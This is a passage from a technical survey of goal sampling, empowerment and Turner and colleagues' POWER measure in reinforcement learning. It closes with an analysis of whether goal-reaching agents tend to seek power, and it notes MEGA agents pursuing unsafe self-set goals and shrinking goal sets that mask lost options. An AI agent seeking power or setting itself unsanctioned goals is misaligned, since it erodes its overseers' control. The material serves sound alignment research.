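where ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose there are four modules, ε is 0.4, and success has risen by 0.3 on pushing and by 0.1 on placing. Reaching is already perfect and stacking still always fails, so neither shows any progress. The probabilities are 0.55 for pushing, 0.25 for placing and 0.10 each for reaching and stacking. The sampler treats the mastered module and the hopeless one exactly alike, although one adds as much as possible to average value and the other adds nothing.

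Because the formula uses the absolute value of progress, a module also gets more practice when performance on it declines. The experimenters tested this by shifting the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, 45% fewer than the 78,000 the same architecture took when it chose modules at random.

The remaining samplers aim to cover the states the agent has reached. An agent that always starts in the same place mostly sees nearby states, so goals drawn in proportion to how often they occurred would mostly be nearby too. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by giving rare states extra weight. It fits a model of how common each state is, weights each stored state by its estimated frequency raised to a power α between −1 and 0, and fits the next goal distribution to the reweighted states.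 If a robot has seen a door closed 90% of the time and open 10% of the time, α = −1 makes the two goals equally likely. A milder α = −0.5 gives 75% and 25%, and repeating the procedure brings them closer together. A real robot arm trained this way learned to open a door with 95% success from camera images, without any task reward.

Pong and colleagues derive their rule from an objective that measures how much information goals carry about the states the agent reaches. They prove that, under certain conditions, the goal distribution converges to uniform over all valid states. One condition is that every valid state has some chance of occurring during the agent's attempts. They note that occasional random actions meet this condition if the agent can get from any state to any other. In the fork-shaped environment, some moves are irreversible, so meeting the condition would depend on resets.

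Ollivier's goal-reaching prior weights states evenly in a different way. It picks a goal state from the recorded data and sets the reward there to one divided by that state's frequency. A state that makes up 1% of the data is the goal 1% of the time, and reaching it gives a reward of 100. Every state in the data therefore counts equally in the expected return, however often it is chosen as the goal.

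MEGA, Pitis and colleagues' method, goes further than covering goals evenly. It takes 100 goals the agent has achieved before, discards those whose low estimated value suggests the agent can't achieve them now, and pursues the rarest of the rest. When the agent reaches that goal, it explores with more random actions, which tends to extend the range of goals it has achieved. In a maze where the best earlier method took about 7.5 million steps to reach 90% success, MEGA was almost 100 times faster. A variant called OMEGA gradually shifts to drawing goals from the desired distribution. The probability of drawing a desired goal is 0 when the agent has reached none of them, and rises to 1 as the achieved goals come to cover the desired ones.

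The samplers differ most in what they do with goals that are very easy or out of reach:

| Sampler | Average that practice approximates | Mastered goals | Unreachable goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All goals in a fixed space | Kept | Kept |
| Goal GAN | Goals with 10% to 90% success, plus earlier goals | Kept only through the store | Mostly dropped |
| CURIOUS | Modules on which success is changing | Random share only | Random share only |
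| Skew-Fit | All states reached so far, roughly evenly | Kept | Absent until the agent happens to reach them |
| MEGA | The rarest goals reached so far | Rarely drawn once common | Dropped if their estimated value is low |

MEGA's filter is imperfect. In a task where a robot arm stacks two blocks on an open table, the agent began to pursue hard-to-reach goals off the table after about five million steps, and its performance got worse. OMEGA avoided this by returning to the desired goals. Pitis and colleagues see this as a sign that an unconstrained agent may start setting itself unsafe goals. It also shows that a sampler may direct the agent's practice toward goals nobody wants, which then take up a growing share of the average.

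### Goals the agent cannot represent

A sampler can draw only goals that the agent's representation can express. In Florensa and colleagues' mazes, 41 numbers describe the state of a simulated four-legged robot, but a goal consists of only two coordinates for the position of its body. Standing on three legs in the corner is a possible state that can't be set as a goal, so an average over positions doesn't measure whether the agent can do it.

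CURIOUS provides a more extreme example by comparing two sets of goals for the same arm and table. In the first set, every goal combined requirements from all the modules, so the gripper had to be at one point while the cube was at another, and so on. No real situation satisfied all the requirements, so the arm never earned a reward and its success stayed at zero. In the second set, the goals came from separate modules, and the arm could learn them. The environment allowed the same abilities in both cases, but the average optimal value was zero under the first set of goals and substantial under the second.

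Even with an adequate representation, "uniform" can mean different things when goals are continuous. Suppose a robot can travel up to 10 metres from its base. Half of its goals lie within 5 metres if they are uniform over distance, but only a quarter do if they are uniform over floor area. A state close to the base would have relatively more POWER under the first distribution. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of goal diversity depends on the choice of coordinates, and they suspect that MEGA succeeds largely because the goal spaces in their tasks are directly relevant to what the agent has to do.

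### Goals written in language

Most samplers only choose goals within the range the agent has already encountered. In their survey, Colas and colleagues regard this as a serious limit on exploration and describe an exception, IMAGINE, which combines parts of familiar sentences into new goals. For example, an agent that knows "grow the red plant" and "grasp the blue lamp" might set itself the goal "grow the blue lamp".

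As this example suggests, many of the new goals will be impossible. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that text-based games are a good place to study such agents, partly because an agent there must learn which of a great many goals are worth practising. They expect that an agent with a limited budget can practise only part of this large goal space and might meet some complex goals only once. A rule like the one in CURIOUS is hard to apply here because it needs repeated tests of the same kind of goal. Either the designer has to sort sentences into kinds, or the agent has to predict its success on a new sentence from its results on similar ones.

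When a pretrained language model writes the goals, as in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, P(g) corresponds to the probability that the model writes task g after the text it has been given, since there is no separate list of goals to sample from. Rewording the prompt can therefore change the goal distribution, and with it the POWER of every state, while the environment and the agent's skills stay the same. Eko, the agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), receives no request for tasks, so an observer would first have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

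Several sentences can also describe the same outcome, so a distribution over sentences differs from a distribution over outcomes. If the model has ten ways of writing "go to the garden" and one of writing "go to the cellar", and all eleven are equally likely, the garden gets ten times as much weight as the cellar. The agent needs a way to judge whether a sentence has come true, and this judgement defines the reward function. Two agents that draw the same sentences but judge them differently therefore have different goal distributions in Turner and colleagues' sense.

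### The fork with one goal at a time

The earlier POWER values for the fork are averages over rewards drawn independently for each state, uniformly between 0 and 1. An autotelic agent more often has goals of the form "be in this state", with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the sampler picks each of the N states as the goal with probability 1/N. Since POWER is a weighted average of future rewards, each goal contributes the discounted share of future steps that the agent can spend in the goal state.

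From the terminal state, the agent can satisfy only the goal of being there. That goal contributes 1 and all others contribute 0, so the POWER is 1/N.

From the lower left state, the agent can stay where it is, which contributes 1 when that state is the goal. When the upper left state is the goal, the agent can be there on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The rescaled weight of these steps is (1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), which equals 1/(1 + γ). The POWER is therefore (1 + 1/(1 + γ))/N.

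From the lower right state, the agent can stay where it is or move up and stay there, so two goals each contribute 1 and the POWER is 2/N.

The fork has eight states: the junction, the terminal state and three on each side. With N = 8 and γ = 0.9, the figures compare as follows.

| State | POWER, independent uniform rewards | Relative to terminal | POWER, one goal state of eight | Relative to terminal |
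|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Lower left | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.191 | 1.53 |
| Lower right | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.250 | 2.00 |

The order is the same, and would be for any γ strictly between 0 and 1 and any N. But the advantage of having more options is much larger with single-state goals. Under independent uniform rewards, even an agent with no choices gets 0.5 on average, because every state gives some reward, whereas with single-state goals an agent that can't reach the goal gets nothing.

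The difference grows with the number of options. If an agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there, its POWER is n/(n + 1) for independent uniform rewards and n/N for single-state goals. Going from 100 options to 50 lowers the first figure from 0.990 to 0.980, because the best of 50 random rewards is nearly as good as the best of 100. It halves the second figure, because the agent can reach only half as many goals. For an agent with narrow goals, losing options therefore matters far more on average than Turner and colleagues' uniform example suggests.

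With some goals, states in the fork that differ in POWER score the same. Florensa and colleagues' coverage depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal in time, so the lower left and lower right states score equally, as they do when every episode ends on arrival.

Goals stated in language can easily cover several states at once. Suppose the agent has three equally likely goals: "be on the left", "be on the right" and "be in the terminal state". From each of the three states in the table, the agent can satisfy exactly one of these goals permanently and can never satisfy the others. With goals this coarse, all three states have a POWER of 1/3, including the inescapable one.

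### Between single goals and white noise

Ollivier's scattered rewards, placed on several random states, fall between single-state goals and independent rewards. In a simplified version, m of the fork's eight states have a reward of 1 each and the rest have 0, with every choice of m states equally likely.

It helps to write the three POWER values in a common form. Let μ be the average reward of one state and M the average of the higher reward in a pair of states. The terminal state has a POWER of μ and the lower right state has a POWER of M. In the lower left state, the agent gets at least the reward of staying, and when the upper state is better it collects the difference on alternate steps. Its POWER is therefore

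μ + (M − μ)/(1 + γ)

For any reward distribution that treats all the states alike, the lower left state lies the same fraction of the way from the terminal state to the lower right state, about 53% at γ = 0.9. The choice of distribution changes only the two ends of the scale.

| Rewards in the fork, γ = 0.9 | Terminal | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state of eight pays 1 | 0.125 | 0.191 | 0.250 |
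| Two of eight pay 1 | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.464 |
| Four of eight pay 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.786 |
| White noise (independent standard normal rewards) | 0 | 0.297 | 0.564 |

As more states carry a reward, the lower right state's advantage over the terminal state falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.86 and then 1.57, because an agent with few options becomes more likely to have a rewarded state among them.

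White noise also differs in that half of its rewards are negative. (Normal rewards are unbounded, but the formula still gives an answer here.) The terminal state has a POWER of exactly zero, because an agent that can't leave is as likely to be stuck somewhere bad as somewhere good. An agent that can choose between two states can avoid the worse one. By contrast, the goals in the experiments above are all things to reach, so an average over them doesn't measure an agent's ability to stay away from something, which is an important part of power in the ordinary sense.

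### A perfect score on a shrinking set of goals

Dropping unreachable goals is sensible when the agent returns to the same starting state before every attempt. Without resets, dropping them can hide a loss of options. Suppose an agent in the fork draws its goals only from the states it can still reach, including its present state. If it steps into the terminal state, its only remaining goal is to be there, so it achieves every goal it sets itself from then on.

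| State the agent is in | Success on goals drawn | Success on all eight | POWER over all eight goals | POWER over reachable goals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 100% | 12.5% | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Lower left | 100% | 25% | 0.191 | 0.76 |
| Lower right | 100% | 25% | 0.250 | 1.00 |

In the last column, each state has its own goal distribution. Comparing states this way is an error, because the scores no longer rank them by what the agent can do in each one. The terminal state scores the same as the lower right state and higher than the lower left one. It scores 1.00 because its distribution puts all the weight on that state, a case Turner and colleagues describe. In the formula at the start of this section, the first part shows the agent's loss on its old goals, and the second part shows the gain from switching to easier goals, which cancels that loss.

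Several of the samplers could behave like this if they ran without resets. Goal GAN would stop generating goals once the agent's success rate on them fell below 10%. MEGA's filter would remove goals that had become unreachable once the value function had learned to assign them low values.

CURIOUS would react more slowly. Suppose its sampler compares the latest 20 tests of a module with the 20 before them, and an agent with perfect success on that module permanently loses the ability to do it. Over the next 20 tests, measured progress goes from 0 to −1, and the sampler gives the module more and more practice. Over the following 20, the old successes drop out of the comparison and progress returns to 0. The module then gets only its random share of practice, as a mastered module does. The faulty-perception experiment did not reach this second stage because the arm could relearn the task.

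Pong and colleagues report something close to a shrinking goal set. They compared Skew-Fit with earlier samplers on simulated robot tasks, and the earlier methods most often failed because their goal distributions collapsed. Without Skew-Fit's reweighting, the proposed goals always showed the door closed and usually showed the puck in its starting position. An agent can do well at such goals by doing almost nothing. The cause differed from that in the fork because these agents had failed to discover options rather than lost them. Pong and colleagues could see the problem because they tested every agent on goals drawn uniformly from all valid states, a distribution the agents never had access to.

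A designer can correct for a sampler's preferences after the fact, as long as the sampler still draws every goal sometimes. If D is the fixed distribution of interest and P is the one the sampler used, then

E_D[ V(s, g) ] = E_P[ (D(g)/P(g)) · V(s, g) ]

so a goal that the sampler draws at a tenth of its intended rate counts ten times as much. The random share in CURIOUS makes this possible for its modules. For a goal that the sampler has dropped completely, P(g) is zero and no weighting can bring it back. The designer then has to write down the list of goals before training and continue to test the agent on all of them, including those it no longer sets itself.

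## Is learning to reach many goals the same as maximising empowerment?

Empowerment is another formal measure of how much an agent can do from a given state. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. Calculating it requires no rewards or goal distribution. Ordinary goal-conditioned training maximises a lower bound on a closely related quantity, so learning to reach goals tends to bring an agent closer to the empowerment of its starting states. But this training does not reward the agent for widening its range of goals or for moving to states with more empowerment.

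### A channel from actions to outcomes

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. They borrowed the idea of a channel from information theory, where it means any process that turns an input into a possibly uncertain output. Here the input is what the agent does and the output is the state it ends up in. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the empowerment of a state s as

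E(s) = max over ω of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of K actions, S′ is the state at the end of it, and ω is a probability distribution over action sequences. I is the mutual information between the two, which is a difference of entropies:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of two bits. The first term is high when the agent ends up in many different states, and the second is low when its actions determine which state it reaches. The maximum over all input distributions is the channel's capacity. It depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, but not on how the agent behaves.

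The coin-tossing machine that made GCIVL's learned values inaccurate gives the agent no empowerment. The first term is one bit because the machine has two outcomes, and the second term is also one bit because the agent's actions don't affect the outcome.

In a deterministic world, the second term is zero and the best ω makes every reachable state equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, a rule that Turner and colleagues quote from earlier literature. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that can step up, down, left or right on a grid. From the central cell it can reach four others in one step, so its empowerment there is two bits.

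### Bits and success rates

Suppose there are four equally likely goals, each a single state, and the agent can end up only in those four states. If it reaches every reachable goal, the two measures compare as follows.

| Goals reachable from the state | Empowerment | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2 bits | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 1 of 4 | 0 bits | 0.25 |

In general, an agent that can reach n of N goals has log₂ n bits of empowerment and a success rate of n/N. Both rise with n, so they rank these states identically. In the state with one reachable goal, however, empowerment is zero because the agent has no influence over where it ends up. It still succeeds a quarter of the time, because the place it is stuck in is sometimes its goal.

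The logarithm matters when the agent's choices involve risk. Suppose there are 16 goals, and one action leads for certain to a state from which 6 are reachable, while another leads with equal probability to a state from which all 16 are reachable or a state from which only one is. The safe action gives 2.6 bits of empowerment and the gamble averages 2 bits, but average success is 0.38 for the safe action and 0.53 for the gamble. An agent maximising average empowerment would therefore choose the safe action, while one maximising average success would gamble.

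Average success and empowerment can also rank states differently when goals are not equally likely. If one of the four goals comes up 90% of the time, a state from which only that goal is reachable has an average success of 0.9 and zero empowerment, while a state from which only the other three are reachable has an average success of 0.1 and 1.6 bits of empowerment.

### Guessing the goal from the result

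The standard way to calculate a channel's capacity is to enumerate all the states, which is hopeless in a large environment. Mohamed and Rezende therefore maximise a lower bound, using a technique that Barber and Agakov had developed. The same technique works when the input is a code z that tells the policy which of its skills to use, instead of a fixed sequence of actions. The information between codes and states is the entropy of the codes minus the uncertainty about the code that remains once the state is known. To calculate that remaining uncertainty exactly, one needs the true probability of each code given each state. The method replaces this with a model, q, that guesses the code from the state:

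I(Z; S) ≥ H(Z) + E[ log q(z | s) ]

The bound is high when the agent uses many codes and q accurately predicts from the states which code the agent was using. An inaccurate q makes the bound too low but never too high, and the bound is exact when q's probabilities are correct.

Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive goal-conditioned learning from this formula in three steps.

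1. Let the code be a goal state, drawn from a fixed distribution. H(Z) is then a constant.
2. Instead of training q, fix it as a bell curve centred on the state the agent is in. This amounts to assuming that the agent was probably trying to get to roughly where it is.
3. Take the logarithm. For a bell curve of width σ, log q is a constant minus the squared distance between state and goal, divided by 2σ².

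Only the distance depends on the policy, so maximising the bound means minimising the average distance to the goals, which is a standard goal-conditioned objective. Choi and colleagues describe the result as a "very loose bound", because nothing adjusts q to the agent's behaviour. The quantity it bounds also isn't quite empowerment, because empowerment is a capacity, which is a maximum over distributions of codes, and here that distribution stays fixed.

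The four-goal example shows how loose such a bound can be. Suppose the guessing rule always gives a probability of 0.7 to the goal where the agent ended up and 0.1 to each of the others. If p is the agent's average success, the bound in bits is

2 + p · log₂ 0.7 + (1 − p) · log₂ 0.1 ≈ −1.32 + 2.81p

This bound is linear in p, so raising it is the same task as raising average success. For an agent that always succeeds, the bound is 1.49 bits and the true information is 2 bits. For an agent stuck at one goal, the bound is −0.62 bits, although information can't be negative. A trained guesser would give the exact figure in both cases.

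Fixing the guessing rule also determines which state each code stands for. Suppose an agent consistently mixes up its goals, going to the second when told to go to the first, to the third when told to go to the second, and so on. It never succeeds, but its codes still carry the full 2 bits, because anyone who knows the pattern can work out the code from the state. Mutual information measures whether different instructions have different results, while goal-reaching also requires the right result for each instruction.

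Some of Choi and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference. They trained a simulated humanoid with 200 codes and a learned guesser, with and without a version of hindsight relabelling. Relabelling made the skills easier to tell apart, raising the guesser's accuracy from 34% to 77% and the score for the information objective from −4.4 to 3.4. But it also made the skills less useful for matching chosen target velocities, where the humanoid's squared error rose from 0.21 to 0.87.

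Training only part of the guesser can be a good compromise. In another experiment, a point moved in two dimensions while random forces pushed it in one of them. Choi and colleagues let the bell curve have a different width in each dimension and adjusted both widths during training. The width settled at 0.37 in the undisturbed dimension and 1.65 in the disturbed one, so the agent was penalised more heavily for misses in the undisturbed dimension. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent in effect learned which part of each goal was worth pursuing, and it reached goals in the controllable dimension faster than an ordinary goal-conditioned agent did.

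### Rewarding a larger goal space

In Choi and colleagues' derivation, H(Z) is constant because someone has already chosen the goals. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) keeps the fixed bell curve but lets the agent learn the goal distribution too. Its objective for a starting state s₀ is

H(Z | s₀) + E[ log q(z | s₀, s_n) ]

where s_n is the state after n actions. The method improves this in two alternating parts. The first part trains the policy with the goal space held fixed. The entropy term then makes no difference and the problem reduces to ordinary goal-conditioned learning, with practice on goals inside the current space and just outside it. The second part adjusts the goal space with the policy held fixed. Here the entropy term rewards a larger space, while the other term penalises goals that the policy misses.

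For example, a robot starts at one end of a corridor and can travel up to 4 metres in the time allowed. Its goals are spread evenly from the starting point to some maximum distance, and the bell curve has a width of 1 metre. If the robot goes as far as it can towards each goal, the objective has the following values, leaving out a constant.

| Goals extend to | Entropy term | Penalty for misses | Total | Average squared miss |
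|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| 4 metres | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| 8 metres | 3 bits | 1.9 bits | 1.1 bits | 2.7 m² |

Ordinary training takes only the last column into account. By that standard, the robot does equally well with goals up to 1 metre away and goals up to 4 metres away. The ordinary objective has no entropy term, so the agent gets no credit for being able to achieve more goals. The samplers in the previous section can widen the range of goals it practises, as Skew-Fit does, but they do this by a separate rule, and the policy is still rewarded only for reaching the goal it has been given.

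The entropy term also solves the problem of an agent scoring perfectly on a shrinking set of goals. In the fork's terminal state, the agent can achieve its only remaining goal, but a single goal has zero entropy. The lower right state has two achievable goals, which give one bit.

In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach positions across a field of 800 by 800 units. The largest area that *Hierarchical Empowerment* cites from earlier work of this kind is 30 by 30, which the earlier method only partly covered. Much of the gain came from stacking levels, so that the goals of one level served as the actions of the level above. However, the method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and each goal space has to be a box with goals spread evenly inside it. A box can't grow past large unreachable areas, so the method would fail in a maze. The goals covered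 only the position of the robot's body, so the experiments don't show how many postures or movements it could control.

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment, which depends on a horizon, the number of steps after which we look at the state. They first object that any choice of horizon is arbitrary and takes no account of the discount rate. In one of their example environments, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as the horizon grows.

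A hub with four rooms has this property. From the hub, the agent can enter any room, but it must return to the hub on the next step. Its empowerment at the hub is 2 bits over an odd number of steps, because it can end in any of the four rooms, and 0 over an even number, because it can only end in the hub. POWER avoids this problem because it counts every step. With independent uniform rewards, the best of the four rooms has an average reward of 0.8 and the hub has an average of 0.5. The POWER of the hub is therefore (0.8 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1.

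Their other objection is that empowerment measures control over the final state, not the whole trajectory. In a small version of their example, an agent spends one step in a left or right black state, then stays forever in a left or right red state. In the first environment, left black leads only to left red, and right black only to right red. In the second, the agent can go from either black state to either red state. In both environments, the agent has a choice of two states after any number of steps, so its empowerment is one bit at every horizon.

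If left black and right red each have a reward of 1, then at γ = 0.9 the black state contributes 0.1 and the red state 0.9 on POWER's scale. The agent can collect both in the second environment, for a total of 1, but in the first it has to choose and can get at most 0.9. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is higher in the second environment whenever rewards are independent and identically distributed across states and γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

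An average over single-state goals doesn't capture this difference. In both environments, the agent can reach any one of the four coloured states equally soon and stay there equally long. An autotelic agent with a fixed set of such goals would therefore have the same maximum score in both, and its training would not reveal that the second environment offers more control. In this case, the average depends more on whether goals can combine several states than on whether it is measured in bits or reward.

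The fork gives a similar result. From the lower left state, the agent can be in either the lower or the upper state after any number of steps, and the same is true on the right. Empowerment is therefore one bit on both sides, although POWER is higher at the lower right state because the agent can stay in the upper state there.

Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment to measure information about whole trajectories. If we count the different trajectories that fixed policies can produce, the lower left state has two (staying, or alternating) and the lower right has three, because the agent can also move up and stay. Their adjusted empowerment is then 1 bit and 1.6 bits. But alternating on the right is never strictly the best choice for any rewards, so it increases the lower right state's adjusted empowerment without increasing its POWER.

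### What the most informative skills leave out

An agent could have as many distinguishable skills as possible and still lack the best policy for many reward functions. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove this by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of discounted time it spends in each state. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces and corners. Every reward function has an optimal policy at one of the corners, and no corner is redundant, since each is optimal for some reward function. An agent prepared for all reward functions would therefore need a policy for every corner.

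Skills that maximise the information between code and state all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward function. However, the state distributions of all the skills in use must also be equally far from the average of those distributions. Under a technical condition on how the corners are arranged, this limits the number of different skills to at most the number of states. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, the limits are 10 skills and 1,024 corners.

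The black and red states show how an agent can fail to learn a useful behaviour. In the environment with a free choice at both steps, the agent can follow four different routes. At γ = 0.9, a set of two skills, left-left and right-right, carries 0.9 bits of information about the states visited, and so does a set of all four routes. The information objective therefore gives the agent no reason to learn left-right, the only route that collects both rewards in the earlier example. An agent that picks the better of its two skills would lose a tenth of the available reward.

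Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a more favourable result for the case where an adversary chooses the reward function after the agent has finished practising. The agent starts with a distribution over states and adapts it to the new reward. Its total loss is its remaining regret plus a penalty for how far the adapted distribution differs from the original. The starting point with the lowest worst-case loss is the average state distribution of the most informative skills. Maximising information pushes the skills apart, but it also minimises the distance from their average to the furthest policy.

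The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly and exactly. A real agent adjusts the parameters of its policy and has to explore to find out how that changes the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation idealised and somewhat unrealistic. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, while POWER and goal-conditioned training both average over goals. An agent with a good starting point for any reward may still be poor at the goals its sampler usually draws.

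### Approaching a capacity and moving to a higher one

Belikov points out that an agent can't literally maximise the empowerment of a state, because empowerment is already a maximum. An agent that "maximises empowerment" might instead be bringing the information its actions carry closer to the capacity of its current state, or moving to states with higher capacity.

Mohamed and Rezende use different parts of their agent to estimate empowerment and to seek it. They use the distribution ω only to estimate each state's capacity, not to control the agent's behaviour. A separate policy uses these estimates as rewards and moves the agent towards states from which it can reach more. Goal-conditioned training, by contrast, improves what the agent does from its given starting states.

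DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a well-known method, rewards skills for being easy to tell apart but gives the agent no incentive to stay where it has influence. In *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022) tested it on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and couldn't reproduce the varied movements of the original work. None of the 50 skills made the cheetah run. Instead, it held fixed poses, including some on its back from which it could hardly move or couldn't recover at all. The skills scored well because the guesser could tell the poses apart.

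Božić and colleagues attribute this partly to each skill running for a whole episode before the environment reset. The cheetah could lie on its back without penalty, because the next skill started with it upright. If several skills had to follow one another within an episode, those starting from an unrecoverable pose would all look alike and receive little reward. These results come from one group's attempt at reproduction, and most of the 50 skills succeeded on three simpler tasks. In two of those tasks, though, losing balance ended the episode at once, which made the failed skills hard to tell apart.

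A reward for information at every step creates the second incentive. Belikov describes such a reward, which on average can't exceed the empowerment of the current state. An agent that maximises the long-run total can increase it by choosing its actions more informatively where it is, but also by moving to a state with higher empowerment.

In the fork, such an agent would earn nothing in the terminal state. On the right, where it always has a choice of two next states, it could earn one bit per step. On the left, it must come back down after every visit to the upper state, so it can average at most about 0.69 bits per step over a long run. The agent would therefore go right at the junction, and POWER ranks the three options in the same order. A goal-conditioned agent goes towards its current goal, and if that goal is the terminal state, training rewards it for entering.

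## Does an agent that can reach many goals tend to seek power?

In environments with a suitable symmetry, an agent that is good at reaching goals takes the branch with more options for at least as many goals as the branch with fewer, because it takes whichever branch contains its goal.

Turner and colleagues prove theorems about how many goals an action is best for. These theorems describe a tendency across goals, but they don't show that an agent pursuing any one of those goals is motivated by power. Similarly, a taxi driver may spend most of the day in the city centre because most passengers want to go there. An observer could predict this from a list of addresses without knowing whether the driver likes the centre.

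### Counting reward functions

The count covers every way of assigning the same eight rewards to the eight states of the fork. If the rewards are all different, there are 40,320 ways. Turner and colleagues call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. They say right is better than left for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

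One branch contains a copy of another if we can pair up their states so that everything the agent can do in the second branch has a counterpart in the first. In the fork, we pair the first state on the left with the first on the right, lower with lower, and upper with upper. The agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and it can also stay in the upper state, so the right branch contains a copy of the left but not vice versa. The proof that right is better for most reward functions then takes four steps.

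1. Take any assignment of rewards that makes going left strictly better than going right.
2. Swap the reward of each left state with that of its partner on the right. The junction and the terminal state keep theirs.
3. On the right, the agent can now do what it previously did best on the left, for the same total. On the left, it can do no better than it could on the right before the swap. Going right is therefore strictly better.
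4. Swapping again restores the original assignment, so two different assignments never turn into the same one. Each assignment that favours left has its own partner that favours right.

The result holds at every discount rate, as long as the agent can enter either branch only by choosing it at the junction. By a similar argument, the lower right state has at least as much POWER as the lower left state for most ways of shuffling a goal distribution.

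This theorem doesn't cover the choice between going right and entering the terminal state. An agent that goes right must spend a step in a state where it cannot stay, so none of its options there exactly matches entering the terminal state immediately and remaining in it. For terminal states, Turner and colleagues use another result, about agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run and so ignore short delays. Such an agent tends not to end up in any given state where it could stay forever, as long as it could settle in others.

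That is true of both the upper right state and the terminal state, but an agent heading elsewhere can pass through the upper right state, whereas it has to avoid the terminal state altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, with the game's usual score removed. If the player is about to meet a ghost on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

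### The fork, goal by goal

A goal-conditioned policy lets us observe this count directly, because we can give the same agent one goal after another. Suppose the policy is perfect and each of the fork's eight states is a possible goal. The agent goes left for the three goals on the left, right for the three on the right, and into the terminal state when that is the goal. If the goal is the junction, every action is equally good, because the agent can neither stay there nor return.

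Left and right therefore tie at three goals each, even though the lower right state has a POWER of 0.250 and the lower left state only 0.191 under the same goals. Being able to stay in the upper right state increases the agent's reward when that state is the goal, but it doesn't change which way the agent should go. An agent whose goal is the upper left state must still go left, however briefly it can stay there. The theorem allows such ties because its condition is only "at least as many".

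When goals cover two states, the tie breaks and going right is best more often than going left. If the upper left and upper right states both give a reward of 1, the agent goes right, where it can collect the reward at every step. If the lower left and upper right states both give a reward of 1, it can stay in either, so the two directions are equally good. Going right is also best more often when each state's reward is drawn independently at random. The table gives the number of goals, or the share of reward functions, for which each first action is best.

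| Rewards in the fork | Right | Left | Terminal | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state of eight pays 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of eight pay 1 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 47% | 29% | 24% | 0% |

The first two rows are for γ = 0.9, and the last is for the limit of a perfectly patient agent. In that limit, going right is best exactly twice as often as entering the terminal state, because the right branch has two states in which the agent can stay. For an extremely impatient agent, only the next state's reward matters, and each of the three actions is best a third of the time. So the tendency to go right depends on both the agent's patience and the layout.

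Even with random rewards, a patient agent would enter the terminal state for almost a quarter of reward functions. The share is large because the fork has so few alternatives. If the agent could choose among 100 places to stay, with independent and identically distributed rewards, each would be best for only 1% of reward functions.

For an agent with a known goal sampler, we don't need a theorem to find out how often it will take each branch. We add up the probabilities of the goals for which that branch is best:

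Pr(right) = Σ P(g), over the goals g for which right is best

With eight equally likely goals, the agent has a definite reason to go right in three episodes out of eight. If the sampler instead picks the terminal state 90% of the time, the agent enters it in at least 90% of episodes. The agent's policy and its ability to reach the other goals are the same in both cases.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

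An action that leads to more POWER is not always the best action for most goals. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. These figures are for independent uniform rewards and a perfectly patient agent.

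A simple building gives the same numbers. From the lobby, a robot can enter a hall or a yard. The hall leads to the yard, and the yard leads to a shed. The robot can stay in any of these three places but can never go back.

From the hall, the robot can settle in the best of three places, which is worth 3/4 on average, compared with 2/3 for the best of the two it can reach from the yard. But the hall is the best of the three places only a third of the time. Otherwise the best place is the yard or the shed, and going through the hall would just delay the robot.

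The hall is better on average because one of the two possible mistakes loses much more reward than the other. If the hall is the best place and the robot goes to the yard, it loses an average of 1/4 per step, forever. If the hall isn't the best place and the robot goes there first, it loses a little reward on the way and nothing in the long run. A loss of 1/4 in a third of cases comes to 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. POWER takes account of the size of a gain, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it does better than the alternatives.

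A goal-conditioned robot with three equally likely goals, one for each place, would go straight to the yard twice as often as it would enter the hall. Each time it goes to the yard, it permanently gives up an option. An agent can therefore be perfect at reaching every goal from its starting state and still usually choose the action that leads to less POWER.

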